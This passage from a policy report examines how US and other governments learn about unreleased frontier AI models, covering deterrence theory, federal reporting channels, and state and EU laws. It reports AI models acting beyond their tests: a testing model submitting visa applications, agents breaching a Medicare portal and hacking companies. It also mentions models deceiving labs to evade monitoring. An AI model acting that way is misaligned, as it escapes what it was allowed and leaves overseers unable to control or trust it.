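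Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a nuclear strike is a discrete event, whereas AI research speeds up gradually as models do more of it. A state could approach almost any threshold in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. A vague line also suits a poorly informed leader, because it is less likely than a precise one to be set at a capability the country's own labs have already passed. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to make their lines clearer over time through detailed talks, and negotiators would have to know what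 their own labs can do. Such talks looked distant in October 2026, when The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

### Measuring a rival against an old yardstick

An outdated picture of domestic labs can also mislead a leader who says nothing. Analysts can overestimate or underestimate how many months behind a rival is, depending on their method.

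Suppose a rival's best model is six months behind the best model in an American lab, and the president's information about American labs is 3.5 months old. Analysts who test the rival's model directly and compare it with that outdated information will report an American lead of only 2.5 months. The president will think the rival is catching up fast, and may relax safety rules or take risks to stay ahead.

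Analysts who can't examine the rival's model might instead take the six-month lead as known and count back from what they believe American labs have. They will then place the rival 9.5 months behind the true frontier. At the current pace of progress, they will underestimate the length of the tasks its models can handle by about half, and the president will be too relaxed about the threat.

Either error could be about as large as the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja cite an estimate by two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, that the United States and China were probably only months apart.

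The clearest observed misjudgement of a rival came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to a report in The Cipher Brief that Arnold quotes in AI Frontiers. But R1 also surprised many leading American AI developers, who knew their own unreleased models, so that knowledge alone would not have prepared policymakers for it. Both groups lacked information about DeepSeek's algorithms, and Arnold argues that analysts who mainly count chips and data centres will miss this kind of progress again.

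Knowing what domestic labs have done would still help officials judge some intelligence reports. Suppose a spy claims that a Chinese lab has halved the cost of training. An official who doesn't know that an American lab did the same last month may dismiss a claim they would otherwise take seriously.

### What "Superintelligence Strategy" needs governments to know

The most widely discussed theory of AI deterrence comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's project before it produces AI that would let the rival dominate everyone else, and fear of sabotage should discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear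 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disrupt a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. The state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. For Hendrycks and Khoja, the most important red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement.

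Hendrycks and colleagues treat states as the actors, and much of the later debate has been about how well one state can monitor another. Arnold fears that a state could attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a real breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, who examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see each other approaching the critical threshold.

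Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to notice and respond. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives states a way to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would have to make threats over a line it can't monitor until inspections begin.

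The theory also depends on each government knowing what its own labs are building. Washington can't be deterred from a project it doesn't know about, and it can't halt that project in response to a threat. Fear of an attack on its data centres might deter the company directly, but the company can't negotiate on behalf of the United States.

Delaney addresses this assumption most openly. He treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that many private companies make the key decisions about AI. He defends the simplification by arguing that the government would probably take a more active role if China started attacking. That is a reasonable prediction, but the timing is dangerous because Washington would still be learning what its labs had done while deciding how to respond to an attack on them.

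An uninformed government would also struggle to understand the first warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if all other communication fails, a rival will learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. A president who knows that an American lab has begun a recursion might understand the warning, but one who doesn't know would see an unprovoked attack on an American company. The warning might not even reach the White House, because the lab's engineers could mistake a covert attack for a technical fault and carry on. Abecassis notes that a lab can restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier save.

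Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. If a president who mistook sabotage for simple aggression were half as likely to back down, the chance would fall to about 13%. The halving is only an illustration, but a war could start at the point where the president decides whether to back down.

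### Two cases from the nuclear age

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945 knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Franklin Roosevelt had not told Truman, his vice president, about it, according to HISTORY.com's *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009). Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, mentioned it shortly after Truman took office but did not press the matter because Truman was under so much strain.

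On 24 April Stimson asked Truman for a meeting. His *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945) said the subject had "such a bearing on our present foreign relations" that the president ought to know about it without much further delay. Truman received the full briefing the next day. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had prepared the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), which estimated that each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

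Truman was already conducting foreign policy in those 13 days. On 23 April, two days before the briefing, he had a blunt meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The United States had no working bomb until July, so he was not misjudging a weapon he could have used, and there is no sign that an earlier briefing would have changed what he said. The episode is better evidence that a new leader can know far less than others in the government, and that an adviser can put off an urgent briefing simply because the leader is busy.

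The other case is something the United States did by accident, which the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). When the US military went on higher alert at the start of the Cuban crisis, an Atlas intercontinental missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, according to a passage by Sagan quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear missiles and bombers, then fitted nine other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads and aimed them at the Soviet bloc and China. Early on 26 October, the base launched the unarmed test missile anyway, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg became a one stop shop for peace activists*.

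While President Kennedy was trying to end the crisis without a war, his air force test-launched a long-range missile from a base where other missiles carried warheads. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not the test schedule could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack. The crisis ended peacefully two days later, so the case is evidence only of a danger. It also concerns a leader's control over events more than any misjudgement of what American missiles could do.

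The closest AI parallels are the 2026 incidents in which models acted on real computer systems outside their tests. If one of those systems had belonged to the Chinese military, Beijing might have suspected a deliberate attack, and the president would have had to explain the incident convincingly within hours.

In both nuclear cases, the people who had the information worked for the government. Stimson sat in Truman's cabinet, Groves was an army general, and Kennedy could have ordered the air force to cancel the test. An AI lab's engineers don't work for the president, and their managers may not realise that something in their logs matters to a negotiation they know nothing about.

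### Why it may matter less than the theory suggests

Most of what deters a great power, such as submarines, sanctions and alliances, is unrelated to unreleased AI models. A president can base threats on these without knowing what Anthropic trained last month, and rivals can see most of them well enough to judge them.

Fearon argues in his essay for Kreps and colleagues that even extremely capable AI is unlikely to overturn nuclear deterrence. A state with hidden or mobile nuclear forces can retaliate after almost any attack, and an attacker would need thousands of untested steps to go right to prevent it. North Korea is tiny next to the United States in population, wealth and warheads, yet its weapons protect it from invasion. In a crisis between nuclear powers, how much each side cares matters at least as much to the outcome as which has the better technology. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring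 the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

Fearon also stresses how long it takes to turn an idea into a weapon. A model might design an excellent drone swarm, but factories still have to build the drones and soldiers have to learn to use them. A president whose knowledge of the model is three months out of date will have plenty of time to catch up before the swarm exists.

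Some causes of war would also remain even if the leader were well informed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. A rival may fear what the United States will do once it is far stronger, and even complete information about today's models can't settle that. Some protective measures don't depend on the leader's knowledge either. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the country's AI industry more resilient, and a well-defended data centre is equally hard to destroy whether or not the president knows about the model inside it.

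These arguments are persuasive about nuclear war and the conquest of territory. They are weaker about preventive attacks, because a rival acts on what it believes. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than how close the technology really is. Fearon may be right that no model could disarm a nuclear power, but a frightened government might attack before finding out.

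They are weakest for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a model almost as soon as it has one. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was ready to use while still unreleased. Fearon allows that a large one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly strengthen conventional military operations, at least for a while. Suppose an American and a Chinese leader are arguing over a blackout in Shanghai, and the Chinese leader asks whether an American model caused it. To answer, the president would need someone to call the labs and know what to ask them. Submarines and sanctions would not provide that information.

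## What does the US federal government learn from the labs today?

No federal law requires an American lab to tell the government that it has built a stronger model. Officials find out through testing agreements, voluntary access, incident notices and phone calls, and in nearly every case the lab chooses when to start sharing information. Labs did have a legal duty to report their largest training runs for about a year, until January 2025.

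### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model capable enough to pose a serious risk to security. Until Commerce defined the term more precisely, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

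Engineers often estimate training computation with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^26. Epoch AI has put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the rule mainly concerned models that the labs had yet to build.

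A lab above the threshold had to report its current and planned training, who held the model weights and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. This applied even to models the lab never planned to release. Engineers know roughly how large a training run will be before they start it, so the government could learn about a model before it was trained.

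The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It also lets the government demand information from companies and inspect their records. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to keep factories supplying the military, and that using it to supervise software companies in peacetime stretched it too far.

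Reports based on computation arrive early but give little information about what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size can produce very different models, and a small amount of further training can add skills later. The red-team results would have provided some of that information, although the labs ran those tests themselves.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of the rule, which would have required quarterly reports that also covered training runs planned for the next six months. Commerce never finalized it. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). No federal rule since then has required labs to report training runs.

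### What CAISI gets to test

The oldest arrangement still running dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models for testing before and after public release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

CAISI's own engineers test what a lab's models can do, so it doesn't have to rely on the lab's claims. It is better informed than Biden's Commerce Department, which mostly received paperwork. But the agreements are voluntary, and the announced terms assume that a public release is coming. A lab that doesn't plan to release a model has no obvious reason to contact CAISI, though it could.

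CAISI's findings also no longer have a direct route to the president. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency inside the Commerce Department, and neither NIST nor the department regularly helps prepare a president for a crisis. Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, required the institute to send the president a report on its safety assessments at least once a year. Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains no similar requirement.

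In a public evaluation in September 2025, CAISI tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and found that DeepSeek's performed worse. All the American models were already public, so the evaluation didn't show how DeepSeek's models compared with any unreleased ones the American labs were using internally.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

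The most important arrangement now in force is the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, after the dispute between Sacks, Bessent and Wiles. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review of a model, down from 90 in an earlier version.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with unreleased models in its third section. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up a system for testing them. NIST's director has only a consulting role. The order does not mention CAISI, the federal body with the most practice in testing American models, so CAISI has no guaranteed place in the system. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer when Axios asked about the omission.

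For a model on its way to release, the order sets out roughly these steps:

1. While the model is still under development, the lab may ask the government whether it qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. The government assesses the model's hacking ability with a classified set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
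4. The lab and the government work together to choose those partners.

The lab can decline at every step. Under this section of the order, access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions, which a lab would reasonably want, but the section doesn't require the NSA or anyone else to report the results to the president.

The threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help design a pathogen, or do the work of a hundred AI researchers, would not qualify on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI partly as an emerging means of attack, and hacking was the danger that had alarmed officials in April. The test may cover more models than its wording suggests, because a model that writes excellent software is usually good at finding flaws in it too. But the NSA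 would learn only how well such a model hacks, which is a poor measure of how fast it is helping the lab build a successor.

Because the tests are classified, a lab may also not know how close its model is to the threshold. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has to ask if it wants to know, and it can choose not to.

The order's 30 days count back from the planned release to partners, which is a strength because that release usually comes well before the public one. Partners probably began using Claude Mythos Preview around the middle of March 2026. If the order had been in force and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government could have had access to the model from the first day of internal use, 24 February, more than a month before Axios reported Anthropic's warnings about the model.

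But 30 days is a maximum, so a lab that gave the government a single day would still be within the terms. The window also helps less the longer a lab uses a model before showing it to partners. If a lab uses a model internally for six months before its partner release, the government first gets access after five months of that use, even with the full 30 days.

### A model with no release date

The order asks for access before developers "plan to release" a covered model to partners. Some models never leave the lab, and if the lab has no plan to release one to partners, the 30-day access period never begins.

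The definition can include a model that a lab intends only for its own engineers, because the NSA's threshold doesn't depend on whether the model will be sold, and the first step applies to models "under development". A lab could submit such a model, and the NSA could designate it. The lab would then have an official judgement of the model's hacking ability, and the government would know that the model existed, but no further step would be required.

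This matters most for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which will probably keep all its models in-house until its final product. It also matters for a larger lab that builds a model purely for AI research. Such a lab would have little commercial reason to ask for an assessment, and the model might never reach the NSA's threshold anyway.

The section ends by ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. That wording covers permission but not reporting, since a lab can report a model without waiting for approval. The order therefore creates no duty to notify but leaves room for a future one.

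A different part of the order may reveal unreleased models by accident. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies, to check newly found software flaws and coordinate the repairs. If a lab suddenly reported hundreds of serious, previously unknown flaws, officials could guess that it had a new model. They would not get this clue from a lab that didn't report the flaws it found.

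### The framework nobody outside has read

The order left the details to a voluntary framework due by 1 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration presented it on 4 August at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and that those present agreed to it. The framework lets the government review frontier models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, including its thresholds and the types of model it covers, and it was still unpublished in September.

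Some of the secrecy is sensible, because a precise account of the hacking tests would show foreign developers what American agencies consider dangerous and might help a lab train its model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to simpler facts, such as whether the framework covers models used only inside a lab or how quickly results reach the White House. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework closed the gap in the access provision or has the same gap.

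Fortune reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. A company that hasn't seen the rules may not realise that its model falls under them, which matters if the next surprising model comes from a lab that wasn't at the meeting.

Labs have cooperated partly because they expect stricter measures if they don't. Sources at leading companies told Axios in May that the labs saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". A voluntary system can work well under that pressure, but it depends on the political mood in Washington and could fade as people get used to a model that once frightened them.

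### Foreign AI gets the intelligence agencies' attention

NSPM-11, the memorandum that ended Biden's annual report, was Trump's directive on AI in national security. It told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It also used the phrase "capability gap", but for the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. In June 2026 the administration was worried that its staff were behind the public. Even if they catch up, they will still be behind the labs, which have unreleased models.

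The memorandum also directs agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, protecting data centres and running joint exercises against AI systems. Officials who work with a lab on its security will surely learn something about what it is protecting. But the memorandum includes no request for labs to describe their models, and participation is voluntary.

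The imbalance between what the government learns about foreign and American labs is clearest in analysis. Under NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, but the memorandum requires no equivalent study of American labs. There are good reasons to keep intelligence agencies away from domestic companies, and Executive Order 12333, the basic rule for US intelligence work, limits what the agencies may collect about them. As a result, an analyst may have a detailed file on a Chinese lab but only press releases about the American lab they are comparing it with.

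A classified annex was due within 90 days of the memorandum. It could contain reporting arrangements that the public text lacks.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Safe Superintelligence did not sign. Trump called the document "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

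The companies made four commitments:

- to adopt technical and other internal controls over their models
- to have an internal team that monitors model safety
- to hire an external auditor
- to have an independent committee of the board review compliance

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a passage on controls meant to "monitor the capabilities" of models, among other things. If the companies follow through, each lab will have a written record of roughly what a president would want to know.

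The Accord set no dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that, on 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines. The White House published them that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

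The December commitments are modest. Stan points out that a company can meet the deadline for an external audit by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The board committee is due to meet a month later, quite possibly before the auditor has found anything.

### Who reads the auditors' findings?

None of the dated commitments requires an auditor to send findings to the government. The only recipient they name is the committee of the company's own board. The auditor works for the company that hired it, so what it learns about an unreleased model will stay with that company unless the company agrees otherwise.

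A lab is more likely to open its systems to auditors who report only to a board, because they won't pass every embarrassing detail to a regulator. A board that hears bad news early can also act on it faster than a government department could. Most companies treat internal audits of their finances this way, but financial auditors also sign an opinion that investors and regulators can read. None of the Accord's published deadlines is for such a document.

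Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the Accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That puts them in a position to ask for a short summary of each audit, which would give them regular information about unreleased models without any new law. It is unclear whether the companies would agree, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force, which might make them more willing.

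### The SI Force and the duty to report incidents

Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who leads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vance and Bessent, the two officials who questioned the labs' chief executives in the spring.

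The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Formally, this is the shortest route from a lab to the president. Clayton's office also oversees the president's daily intelligence briefing, so if he learned of a new model, he could have Trump briefed on it the next morning.

The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

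The SI Force had already made its strongest demand of the labs on 9 October, when its leaders declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that notification was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not mention penalties. The statement also cites no law. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI breaks out of its test environment.

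The incident behind the statement shows how late such news can reach the government. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, and that it had discovered this in late September. The department had held the first application for about five months without knowing that an AI model had sent it. Officials said that they had processed none of the 20 and that the model had not broken into any of the department's systems.

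Other labs were also slow to disclose incidents. Fischer and Presta report that after an agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked.

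Michael is building a permanent system through which labs would give early warning of hacks, security breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards. At the time, the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. If it lapses, lawyers may advise labs to share less, even though the SI Force is asking for more information.

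Unlike the June order, the demand for incident reports covers any model, released or not. The visa applications, for example, came from a model in testing. But labs file these reports only after something goes wrong. A lab with good containment could run a far stronger model for a year and have nothing to report, while a careless rival with a weaker model reported incidents every month. An official who judged the labs by their incidents might conclude that the careless lab had the stronger model.

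Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can order companies to answer questions under oath-like reporting rules, a power the rest of the SI Force lacks. In September 2025 it demanded information from several makers of AI companion chatbots, and it could in principle ask about internal models too. But its job is consumer protection and competition, and its lawyers would be looking for violations, so engineers probably wouldn't talk freely to them about what they have just built.

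### The channels side by side

The table includes informal contact because that is how senior officials heard about Mythos in March 2026, before the June order or the SI Force existed.

| Channel | What triggers it | What the government gets | Does anyone check? | A model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | Training above 10^26 operations, current or planned | Training plans, security measures and test results, sent to Commerce | Commerce could demand records; labs ran the tests | Covered |
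| CAISI agreements | A lab offers a model, usually before release | Access to the model, for CAISI | Yes, CAISI runs its own tests | Only if the lab offers it |
| Executive Order 14409 | A lab asks for an assessment or plans a partner release | A judgement of hacking ability, then up to 30 days' access | Yes, with classified tests | The lab may ask for an assessment; no date for access |
| August 2026 framework | Unpublished | Review of frontier models | Unpublished | Unknown |
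| NSPM-11 partnerships | A company is willing | Security cooperation, with no required account of models | No | No duty to mention it |
| White House Accord | Deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | A public timetable; no commitment to share audit findings | An auditor whom the company hires | The audit may cover it, but the findings can stay with the board |
| SI Force notices | An incident | The lab's account of what happened | No routine check | Covered, but only after an incident |
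| Informal contact | A lab decides to call | Whatever the lab chooses to tell | No | Only if the lab mentions it |

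## What must labs tell US states, the European Union, Britain and China?

California already requires the largest labs to report on the risks of models they use internally, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act may require more, depending on how regulators and courts interpret it. Britain relies on the labs' consent, and China's main rules on generative AI exclude models that a company uses only in-house. The offices that receive the reports in California, New York and Brussels have no duty to tell a president or prime minister what is in them.

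### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Biden's order used the same figure, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, so a lab can exceed the threshold by fine-tuning a model it already has.

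A lab must publish a report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to trusted partners seems to count, so a programme like Project Glasswing would trigger a public report even though the model is unreleased. For models used only internally, labs have to send only confidential reports, and only if their revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

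These larger companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose themselves. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

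- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- it escapes the control of its developer or user

A leader could learn little from such a summary. The law doesn't require a lab to include the model's name, the date training ended or a list of what the model does well. If an internal model had doubled the speed of a lab's research, the lab could leave that out and truthfully report only that its safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe low.

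California's $500 million revenue threshold probably excludes Safe Superintelligence, the company most likely to keep its models in-house. The company has no product on sale, so it presumably earns far less than that. If so, it does not have to send California summaries of internal risk, however strong its models become. It would still have to report serious incidents once it had started a large enough training run.

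A quarterly schedule is also slow compared with the labs' release cycles. METR's joint risk report for February and March 2026 found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). If a lab starts using a model internally at a random point in the quarter and releases it two months later, there is a one-in-three chance that the public will have the model before the next summary is due.

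### A stolen model may not count as an incident

Any lab above the training threshold, whatever its size, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the lab must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to a loss of control over the model. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied the best unreleased model in the country, SB 53 would not require the lab to report the theft, though a president about to negotiate with that foreign government would very much want to know about it.

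Only one kind of incident qualifies even if nobody is harmed. A lab must report a model that deceives it to get around the lab's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted to the State Department would almost certainly not have met this standard.

### Can a summary filed in California reach the president?

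California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general to pass incident reports to the federal government. They may also pass on whistleblower reports from lab employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents.

The clause doesn't mention the quarterly summaries, which another provision requires the office to restrict to personnel with a "specific need to know". California therefore has explicit authority to send the federal government an engineer's complaint about an internal model, but not the company's own account of that model. Kwon and Casper don't make this distinction when they describe the power to share reports.

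Despite the omission, the office can share the summary with a federal official if it decides that the official needs to know, or a federal agency might demand it. But a president can't count on either, and the officials who prepare presidential briefings may not know that the summary exists.

Even an incident report might not reach the federal government. The law allows but doesn't require the state to send it, and doesn't name an agency to receive it. The state must also first give serious weight to trade secrets and national security. From 2027 the office will also write an anonymised annual report on incidents, which won't cover the quarterly summaries.

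### New York's version

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought its main definitions into line with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from California's law, mostly in ways that keep the government better informed.

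| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the lab chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
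| Register of large labs | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years |
| Power to share the summaries with other governments | Not mentioned | Yes, at the office's discretion |

As the last row shows, information from labs could reach the White House more easily through New York. New York's office may send the quarterly summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include the SI Force. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could in principle require labs to list their unreleased models without waiting for the legislature.

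The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A model that runs in a Texas data centre and serves only staff in San Francisco may fall outside it. A lab would find it harder to argue that the act doesn't apply if its New York employees also used the model.

The federal government could also become the first to receive incident reports. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least about as strict. If the SI Force's demand for incident notices became such a standard, a lab could satisfy California by reporting to the federal government, but New York would still require a copy at the same time.

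### How a model can slip past the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws, the EU's rules and a proposed federal law, and found three gaps that could hide internal models from regulators.

One problem is that the laws' scope is unclear. Both states require labs to explain how they review a model's risks before they "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A lab could let 50 engineers work with a model for two months and still call this testing.

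Another gap arises because labs assess systems at fixed points, but the systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a lab that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more. If the lab judges each change too small to matter, it has no reason to tell anyone before the next quarterly summary, which doesn't have to include the test results.

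Regulators still can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights. That is far more than either state can get, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register partly solves this by giving officials the names, owners and contact details of the large labs, though it doesn't list their models.

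The third gap is the most serious for a head of government, because advisers can't ask a lab about a model they have never heard of. If they know the model exists, they can call the lab to check a vague or outdated summary.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a general-purpose model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let it do things. The Act applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, including "for own use in the Union", but to a model only once the provider places it on the market. On a quick reading, a lab therefore has no obligations under the Act for a model it keeps off the market.

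Pistillo argues that this reading is probably wrong, for the following reasons:

1. A model is of little use inside a lab until engineers connect it to code, computers and other tools, which makes it part of a system.
2. When the lab's staff in Europe start working with that system, the lab has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model built into its provider's own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the system is in service.
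4. The rules for models therefore apply even if no customer ever uses the model.

Kwon and Casper also accept this route, citing an earlier version of the paper. The route's weak point is an exemption in the same recital for a provider's own model, if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lab's lawyers would surely start with this exemption, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote.

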